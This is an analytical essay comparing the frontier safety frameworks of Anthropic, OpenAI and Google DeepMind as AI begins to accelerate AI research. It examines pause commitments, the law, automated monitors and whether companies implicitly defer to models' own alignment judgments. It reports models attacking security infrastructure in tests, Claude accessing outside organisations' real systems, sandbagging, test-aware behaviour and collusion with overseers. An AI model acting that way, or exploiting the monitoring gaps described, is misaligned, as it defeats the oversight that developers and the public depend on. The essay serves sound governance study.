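The result also depends heavily on which models are included. In the autumn, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because METR added new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That conclusion would probably have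 been wrong, even though public models were the best evidence available to outsiders.

Separating AI's contribution from other causes of progress is even harder. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these models without much help from AI, and benchmark scores would still have risen quickly. A company that measured only scores could mistake the gain from one good idea for the start of AI self-improvement.

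METR tries to account for such causes with its 80 percent figure, and much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions is in the redacted pages. If AI supplied only half of the 1.9-fold acceleration, Anthropic would be at 1.3 times the rate it would manage without AI, and a forecast of reaching 2 soon would be much less convincing. If AI supplied all of it, the company would be at 1.9, almost at the threshold.

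## How do the three sets of safeguards compare, and how binding are they?

The three companies promise or recommend quite different safeguards at their AI research thresholds:

| Company and level | Against outside theft | Against misuse by insiders | Against the model's own misalignment | If this isn't in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plans security research; recommends about SL4 to the industry | Plans central logs; recommends limits on all staff, including the chief executive | Must publish Risk Reports; plans alignment assessments; recommends a strong argument for safety | Must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at this level can show that it is safe |
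| OpenAI, High | Must have a list of security controls | The same controls, which also cover insiders | Nothing specific | Can't deploy the model |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Must halt development until it has specified the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, both levels | Recommends SL3 or SL4; accepts other security it judges adequate | Part of the same security levels | Must have a safety case | Can't release the model or use it for high-risk internal work; can keep training it if security is adequate |

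As written, OpenAI's rule for its Critical threshold is the strictest, because it is the only one that stops development outright. Google DeepMind's safety case requirement applies at a lower level of capability. Anthropic's binding rules mostly cover what it must disclose.

### Safeguards that even an aligned model would need

Even if a company knew that its model had exactly the goals its developers intended, it would still have to protect the weights from theft and guard against its own staff, because a thief or an engineer with enough access could retrain the model to have other goals. People might also struggle to keep up with research that moved several times as fast as before.

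The company could drop its alignment assessments, its tests for deception and any monitoring meant to catch a model sabotaging its successor. Other safeguards would remain useful because they also protect against people. For example, a rule that two people must approve any change to critical infrastructure can stop a thief with a stolen password, a disloyal engineer, or an AI agent working from that engineer's account.

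The only specific safeguard OpenAI requires at High is security, which would make sense if it already knew its models were aligned. In 2025, Anthropic judged that the danger at its own early threshold generally came from sabotage by AI systems, not from theft. The two thresholds describe fairly similar abilities, so the companies seem to have disagreed about where the danger lies.

Insiders get less attention than thieves or misaligned models. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that they didn't significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address. Anthropic now promises to maintain this standard whatever its competitors do, but it recommends that developers control even their most privileged staff, which goes well beyond its own commitment.

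OpenAI came closer to covering both kinds of danger when it wrote safeguards for Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It required protection against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions, including during internal development. To test the second protection, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after its agents had misbehaved in a similar way at Hugging Face, so the result is weaker evidence about forms of sabotage that nobody has seen yet.

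### How firm the promises are

OpenAI has had to apply its rule for Critical only once. It determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and released the model 27 days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). So far, the rule has delayed a release by a few weeks but has not permanently stopped one.

Google DeepMind's safety case requirement is arguably the firmest rule that could apply soon, because the company doesn't have to write a new standard first and the requirement doesn't depend on what competitors do. Its weakness is that Google DeepMind decides both whether AI has "substantially" accelerated its research and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

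Anthropic's promises to disclose information and follow certain procedures are easier to check, and Anthropic has described in some detail how it would catch violations. It must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading. Staff can report violations anonymously and can send their reports to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Board gets quarterly updates on these staff reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

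OpenAI's framework has fewer such provisions. Employees can raise concerns about violations and request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information.

Precise rules are easier to enforce because it is clearer when a company breaks them. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed several cases where it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic could identify these small failures because the policy was specific. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to make a "strong argument".

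The companies can also change their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can therefore remove limits on their own decisions unless the board steps in.

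### What happens when a competitor is less careful

All three frameworks allow for careless competitors. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

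Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

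Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless. Under its current policy, it starts with weaker ones and must strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other's safeguards. If they can't tell how careful a competitor is, OpenAI has to keep its own standards, but Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply.

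Suppose a careless developer releases a model that can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close behind with similar models and unfinished safeguards. OpenAI would have to halt until it had specified its safeguards, though it could then set them lower than it otherwise would. Google DeepMind would be allowed to protect its weights no better than other developers do, but it would still need a safety case before using the model for research. Anthropic could continue, and with approval from its Board and Trust, it could justify this mainly by arguing that the competitor's model was dangerous anyway.

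That kind of argument is fairly good for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one public model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned model is a separate danger. If one company's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a second company deploys a model with an independent 2 percent chance, the total risk is almost 4 percent. Unlike Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment, although its condition about overall risk might rule out the worst uses of the clause.

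### The dispute over Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a public promise that it wouldn't build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to, even if nobody else did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this language.

Critics saw this as a broken promise. They argued that people had relied on it, including when making career decisions, and some recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding. They also objected that a promise to pause under certain conditions is worth little if the company can rewrite it as those conditions approach.

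Anthropic answers that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the old promise was never unconditional, because of the clause about competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had recommended such clauses in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* in 2024. But this defence is only partly convincing, because the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding. Anthropic also rewrote the policy instead of using the clause, and it still acknowledges in the July version that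 the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund wrote their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the views in it are their own. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but one that deploys a model after publishing a report that admits high risk probably won't get the same reaction.

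They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the clause about competitors, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and disclose more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

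They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Later events seem to support this. In November 2026, under a policy with much milder consequences for crossing a threshold, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Its legal duties to investors may also explain the disclosure, but it is hard to imagine the company volunteering the same conclusion if that had meant stopping work.

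Williams and Freund still criticize Anthropic for setting its own goals, grading its own progress and deciding what to redact. They say it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the deployment of very capable models, without giving up much. They also warn that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. And they argue that if the real problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

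In November, Anthropic's Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These laws would resemble the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but would apply to everyone.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called this substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also paused training in September and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. So a leading company can evidently slow down alone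 for a few weeks. It is less clear whether one could do so for a year, and the collective action argument is much stronger for a slowdown that long.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes part of this a legal duty. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial next to the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November, according to WPXI, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

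The law also covers internal use. A developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

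But SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards a company must have, or when it must stop. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain ways an AI model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include a model evading its developer's control, but not AI research simply becoming much faster. A company could therefore probably comply without an AI research threshold.

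Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's requirements elsewhere. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and its legal document leaves out the rule about halting at Critical. A regulator could argue that the better-known policies are legally binding too, but the companies have given themselves a good argument that they aren't.

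Google DeepMind has no separate framework of this kind, so it presumably must follow its Frontier Safety Framework. That framework may therefore have the most legal force of the three, even though it gives its company the most discretion.

SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework either. The company has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February rewrite under this rule, since it published the new policy and gave its reasons.

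New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law, including on internal use and on complying with a published framework. But developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks, including loss of control, are acceptable. Signatories must also protect model weights against theft or sabotage by the models themselves, which the code's security rules treat as potential insider threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code.

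Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and they can use the code to show that they comply with it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. This is a much more serious threat than California's fine. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could presumably try to consider its competitors' behaviour. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

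None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it uses a new model to build the next one. The legislation Amodei proposes would come closer. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, it would require companies to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and authorities could block deployments that posed unacceptable risks. Critics of Amodei's earlier proposals questioned whether tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards.

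## Does any framework say when to trust a model's judgment about alignment?

None of the three companies has a framework that specifies when a model's judgment about alignment may replace a human's, and none rules it out. Anthropic comes closest by recommending how to treat evidence that AI helped produce. All three leave the final decision to people, but they mostly don't specify what those people must be able to check.

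### Anthropic's standard for evidence

The closest passage comes at the end of Anthropic's recommendations for automated research. Anthropic writes that by this point, AI systems might be doing "much of the research and analysis" behind risk assessments, and might also be very good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. In that case, analyses of threats from AI should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully assess whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

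Anthropic doesn't specify how high "very high" is, or who should do the considering. Suppose Claude has graded a new model's tests and Anthropic wants to check whether it graded them honestly. Anthropic could have staff regrade a sample by hand or ask a second copy of Claude to look for signs of tampering. Either might count as careful analysis, but the second copy could have the same fault as the first.

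Because this is a recommendation to the industry, Anthropic hasn't generally promised to follow it. But its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead calls for a strong argument "along the lines of" these recommendations. So the standard for evidence arguably binds Anthropic in that situation, but not in a close race.

Anthropic's procedures are more specific about who does the work. "Internal subject matter experts" conduct the risk assessments and draft the Risk Reports. These experts are presumably people, but the procedures don't stop them from asking Claude to run the tests, write the first draft and list its weaknesses.

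Anthropic also plans to have AI judge AI directly. Under its "eyes on everything" plan, AI will search the company's development logs for worrying behaviour, including by AI systems. If the search finds nothing in a log, probably nobody will read that log. The model's small judgment about alignment then goes unchecked, and this will happen an enormous number of times.

The policy does require some review in hindsight. If Anthropic decides between Risk Reports to start using a significantly riskier model internally, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. For example, if Claude wrongly cleared a model in March and staff found out in June, the next report should discuss that mistake.

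### OpenAI's claims about values and oversight

OpenAI treats value alignment as something to establish about the model under review. It doesn't go on to let a model with good values decide whether another model is safe.

That step would need different evidence. A model could pass the tests OpenAI suggests for value alignment and still be a poor judge of an experiment's quality. An honest mistake in grading thousands of transcripts wouldn't look like deception or scheming.

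OpenAI's claim about oversight is that "effective AI and human oversight" of a model's actions detects and prevents harm. The "and" suggests that people have to be involved, but in one of OpenAI's examples they see only what a monitoring AI refers to them. Their role is also optional in the evidence for value alignment, which may come from user reports, monitoring "or manual inspection".

OpenAI gets closer to the problem in its list of topics for further research. One topic, "Undermining Safeguards", includes models that collude with the models overseeing them or plant vulnerabilities in a safeguard's code. If OpenAI discovers this ability or tendency in a model rated High or Critical in any category, it must show that its safeguards still work despite it. This is a good rule and could already apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it takes effect only after OpenAI discovers the ability or tendency.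 Successful collusion is hard to discover, especially if the overseer is the model checking for it.

OpenAI has a more cautious response to sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, it can use a conservative upper estimate of the model's capabilities. The equivalent for alignment would be to assume that the model is hostile. OpenAI suggests making this assumption when it tests its monitors, but doesn't require it when a model's favourable verdict is part of the evidence.

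### What Google DeepMind's safety cases may rest on

Google DeepMind defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For AI research, the argument might rest on how effective the safeguards are relative to the model's capabilities, how severe related events have been, and "information pertaining to model propensities", meaning what the model is inclined to do.

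Information about propensities is evidence about alignment, and Google DeepMind doesn't restrict where it comes from. It could come from red-teamers, researchers who study the model's internal workings, or another Gemini model that has questioned the first one. The word "assessable" implies that someone can assess the argument, but that could be an AI or a person using AI.

The company expects to rely partly on expert estimates, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This is realistic, since nobody can measure alignment precisely. But who makes these judgments becomes more important as a safety case relies on them more.

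The same gap exists at the stealth level, where Google DeepMind can accept the risk if it considers a model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. This is the most direct use of an alignment judgment in any of the three frameworks, because the company can approve the model on that basis without relying on extra safeguards. The framework would allow the judgment to be based mainly on another model's opinion.

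### The five conditions

No framework fully meets any of the five conditions for an explicit rule permitting deference:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a model may settle | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evidence that it can be trusted to judge | None specified; recommends very high standards for analysis of threats from AI | Tests of the model under review, not of a model acting as judge | None specified |
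| Who grants the trust | Not stated; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk assessments | Not stated; the chief executive or a delegate accepts risks | Not stated; "the appropriate governance function" accepts risks |
| Check that remains | Outside review in some cases; later review of some internal deployments | The board can reverse decisions | Material updates to a safety case go back for review |
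| How trust ends | No trigger; must report notable changes to safeguards | Reviews safeguards that seem not to work | May revise a safety case after incidents |

The entries on who grants the trust come close to answering this question but don't. A chief executive who approves a deployment accepts the risk of that model, but hasn't decided whether the model that examined it is reliable enough to believe next time. The frameworks don't assign that decision to anyone.

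### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has been more explicit outside its policy. UA.News reports that, in an amended version of its filing for the share sale, Anthropic expressed doubts about letting Claude build frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and raised the possibility of a policy change to keep people in control. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always noticed significant accelerations in its research straight away and might miss one in future.

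Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that AI helping to build its successors could pass on its flaws, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

This is the closest Anthropic has come to saying that Claude's judgment isn't good enough to rely on alone. But the statement is about the whole job of building a new model, so Anthropic could keep people in charge of that job and still let Claude decide whether each new model was aligned. To prevent this, a revised policy might require human approval for particular research decisions, such as changing the alignment tests a new model has to pass.

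The filing also doesn't bind Anthropic the way a rule would. Any company that sells shares to the public must disclose what could go wrong, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The statement about Claude is an expectation, which can change without anyone breaking a promise. If Anthropic decided next year that Claude could safely build a model alone, it might have to tell investors, but the filing wouldn't forbid letting Claude do so. Staff would have to follow a rule in the policy and could report violations, and the company would need its Board's approval to change the rule.

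Regulators can also influence what a filing says. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission may ask for a fuller discussion of risks before a filing becomes public, and companies often revise their text in response, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic amended its filing confidentially five times. The article cautions that companies also make many changes for their own reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which sentences a regulator prompted.

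Still, misleading investors is expensive, so the filing is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic believed in November. It is much weaker evidence of what the company will do once its models improve. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI still needs people to help build its successors and to understand the work, but that this could change "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic keeps people in the process partly because Claude can't yet do the work without them. Once it can, they will stay only if the company decides to keep them or a law requires it.

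The filing also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's existing rules require an outside review. On 10 November the company reported that it had met its AI research threshold, because of the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. But as Zinner points out, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concludes that this model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible. However, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic's policy requires one only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic could argue that it has no such model yet, so heavy redactions don't yet make a review compulsory.

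### The argument that silence amounts to deference

One can argue from the thresholds to an implicit deference policy as follows:

1. Past the threshold, models do most AI research, including safety research.
2. The company may continue development as long as it has the listed safeguards.
3. None of those safeguards reserves judgments about alignment for humans.
4. So the company may, by default, rely on its models' judgments about alignment.

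The conclusion is only about what the frameworks permit. A company could have such a policy and never use it.

Reaching a threshold doesn't always mean that models do most of the research. OpenAI's High level describes an assistant, and METR found that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers, even though their research is much faster. Google DeepMind's automation level covers only the teams that make AI more capable, so people might still do most of the alignment work. Models are more likely to do most of the research at OpenAI's Critical level, which means fully automated AI research, and under Anthropic's replacement test, which covers all its research scientists and engineers. Even these thresholds describe what models can do, so a company could still keep people in some of those jobs.

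But the argument also works with a weaker premise, that models produce more of the safety evidence than people have time to check. This is much more plausible, and it can happen while people still direct the research. Anthropic warns of something like it, that AI might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments.

The second premise is mostly true of Anthropic, which can continue unless one of its two commitments to delay applies. It is only partly true of Google DeepMind, which can keep training a model that has reached a research CCL but can't use the model to automate research until the company has a safety case and has accepted the remaining risk.

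OpenAI explains that a major acceleration in AI research could leave its "current oversight practices" unable to identify and deal with new risks. One response would be to let models take over oversight, but OpenAI's rule at the Critical threshold is to halt development until it has specified better safeguards. The rule doesn't settle what those safeguards will be, and they could well include letting models judge alignment.

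### Does human approval answer the argument?

The third premise faces the best objection, which is that people must approve the important decisions at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next, so they have to judge the evidence itself. At OpenAI, the chief executive or "a person designated by them" must accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind doesn't name anyone, but its governance function presumably consists of people. On this view, the frameworks already reserve alignment judgments for humans.

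The reply is that these people may be approving analysis they can't check. Imagine 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which are misaligned. An honest AI examiner clears 95 percent of the sound models and 20 percent of the misaligned ones. That makes 855 sound models and 20 misaligned ones, so about 2 percent of the cleared models would be misaligned.

Now suppose that in 30 of the 100 bad cases, the examiner has the same fault as the candidate and always clears it. It also clears 20 percent of the other 70, so 44 misaligned models get through, and the misaligned share of cleared models rises to about 5 percent. The examiner's memos might read the same in both situations, so an executive who saw only the memos couldn't tell which risk they were accepting.

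Defenders of the frameworks could answer that executives routinely approve things they can't check. A chief executive who signs off on an assessment of biological weapons risk trusts the biologists and doesn't repeat their laboratory work, so relying on experts isn't in itself a failure of oversight. But the biologists have no special connection to the model they are assessing, while an AI examiner may be an earlier version of that model, with much of the same training. The executive also has decades of experience with how human experts go wrong, but very little with how models do.

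So human approval prevents deference to the model only if the approver has their own reasons for rejecting its judgment. The frameworks allow approvers to look for such reasons, and conscientious approvers will, but the frameworks don't require it.

Another objection is that a framework may not include all of a company's safety rules. Anthropic calls its policy "only one part" of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than its framework specifies. Either company could have an internal rule against relying on models' alignment judgments. Such a rule would make deference less likely, but unless the company publishes it, outsiders can't know that it exists or notice if the company drops it.

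A framework's silence about a practice isn't always an implicit policy. For example, the frameworks don't forbid a company from deciding whether a model is aligned by tossing a coin, but no company is tempted to do that. Silence matters more when there is strong pressure to do what the frameworks don't mention, and all three companies already plan to use AI for parts of their oversight.

### How far the argument holds for each company

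For Anthropic, the argument mostly holds. A check that could prevent deference needs both independent reasons and the power to overturn the verdict, and Anthropic's policy tends to give these to different people. Outside reviewers can bring independent reasons, but they can't block a decision and usually comment after the company has made it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can overturn the verdict, but they need only consider the report, feedback from staff and whatever outside feedback is available. That feedback may contain good independent evidence, but nothing guarantees it.

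The Long-Term Benefit Trust could help, because it can ask for an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval if its case relies heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are. But thezvi reads the investor filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and doubts that it is really a safety body.

Under the law Amodei proposes, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test new models, and regulators could block training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The same side would then have both the evidence and the power to act on it, which would greatly weaken the argument, provided the regulators didn't themselves depend on AI examiners.

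At the High level, OpenAI's framework places almost no limit on deference to the model, because it lists no safeguards against misalignment for a model that is good at AI research. This matters less if the model is still only an assistant, and OpenAI's newer safety reviews may provide much of the missing protection in practice. At the Critical level, the argument fails while the rule is to halt. Whether it holds later depends on the standard OpenAI has yet to write. If that standard requires only "AI and human oversight", in the loose sense of the current examples, the argument will hold with far more at stake.

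Because Google DeepMind requires a safety case, the argument doesn't hold there as a claim about using models by default, but it does hold as a claim about judging them. As far as anyone can tell from the framework, the company would comply even if one Gemini model tested another, a third wrote the safety case, and a committee approved it after reading a summary.

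## Where do developers already rely on models to judge safety?

Models already make a huge number of safety decisions, but most of them are very small. At Anthropic, automated monitors check everything AI agents do on its main internal platform, and people see only a tiny fraction of the results. On bigger questions, such as how risky a new model is, models do research and give advice, and people decide. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic because it has published much more on the subject than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

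| What the model does | Its role | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews Anthropic's draft risk assessment | Recommendation | Staff read the review and choose how to respond |
| Runs alignment experiments | Task | Researchers inspect methods and results |
| Lets an agent's action through or blocks it | Decision | Nothing before the verdict takes effect |
| Sorts records of agents' work | Decision if it clears a record, recommendation if it flags one | About 50 cases a week |
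| Searches old transcripts for incidents | The same | Some of the transcripts it flags |

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Before publishing the report, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the section on that risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model could read internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, and the review took 24 minutes.

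Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the section candid, and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Claude found no claim it thought was knowingly false. But Claude wrote that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed on a collection of alignment research, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. These failures matter because a model that has learned what the tests look like might behave well only when it recognises a test.

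Claude's other complaint was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when the company could have published a more abstract version.

Anthropic treated Claude's review as a recommendation and gave it limited weight. It called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so. The review mainly benefited readers, who learned from it that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level.

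Claude's criticisms are more useful than its praise. When Claude reports that a mechanism failed, staff can check for themselves, so they hardly need to trust it. Its judgment that the section was candid overall is harder to check, because someone would have to search the same messages and documents that Claude searched. A model that wanted to protect its developer could also have written the same praise.

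Anthropic also asked a fairly narrow question, since a company can honestly report everything it knows and still reach the wrong conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the conclusion itself in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

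Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. METR therefore had far less access than Claude but far more independence. Anthropic plans for future reviewers to have both. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

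### How much research Claude leads

The same publication introduces three measurements: how much AI research AI does itself, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and how Anthropic divides its computing power. One worry is that AI will shift from collaborating with people to making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

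Anthropic measures the first of these with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest step AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the step below, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at one of these two steps, and none was fully autonomous.

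A supervisor may not check much, though. Someone could ask Claude to measure how often a new model lies, glance at the chart it produces and still count as supervising. The index therefore gives a rough idea of who does the work, but doesn't show whether anyone would have caught a bad result.

In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety. Safety made up about 12 percent of the portion that AI drove, which implies that safety research relied on AI about twice as heavily as Anthropic's research did on average. For example, if AI drove 30 of every 100 units of computing power, safety would get 6 of the 100 units and 3.6 of the 30, so AI would drive 60 percent of safety research. One week is a small sample, and computing power is a poor measure of the importance of work, but the figures suggest that safety is one of the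 areas where Anthropic has handed the most work to AI.

### Monitors that clear agents' work

In August, an automated monitor checked every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before they could carry it out. It usually finished each check within seconds, and it blocked about one action in 47,000. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked more than 21,000.

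Another system examines records of agents' work afterwards and can find problems that develop gradually or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged.

An action that the first monitor allows goes ahead, and people rarely see a transcript that the second system clears. Many of these verdicts are about ordinary mistakes, but some are about alignment, so Anthropic already defers to its monitors on some questions about alignment.

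The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through. Suppose 2,000 of the 21,000 blocked actions were harmful. If the monitor catches 80 percent of harmful actions, it missed another 500. If it catches only 20 percent, it missed 8,000. Anthropic's published block rate would be the same in both cases.

By default, OpenAI pauses training after a serious alarm. This relies heavily on the monitor but errs on the side of safety, since a false alarm mostly wastes time and computing power. Neither that rule nor Google DeepMind's response team helps if the monitor fails to raise an alarm.

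People couldn't read everything that agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. Staff have responded by building tools that make the agents' work more visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. This is probably the only practical option, but it puts another layer of software between people and the work they are supposed to oversee.

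### Searching old records for failures

Anthropic has also used models to look for past incidents, with mixed results. In July, to save time, it relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access. The agent looked for cases where Claude had got into other organisations' real systems, and the search found three.

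According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered them in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

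People couldn't have done the second search, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. But the gap in the first search was exposed only because an outside evaluator needed data.

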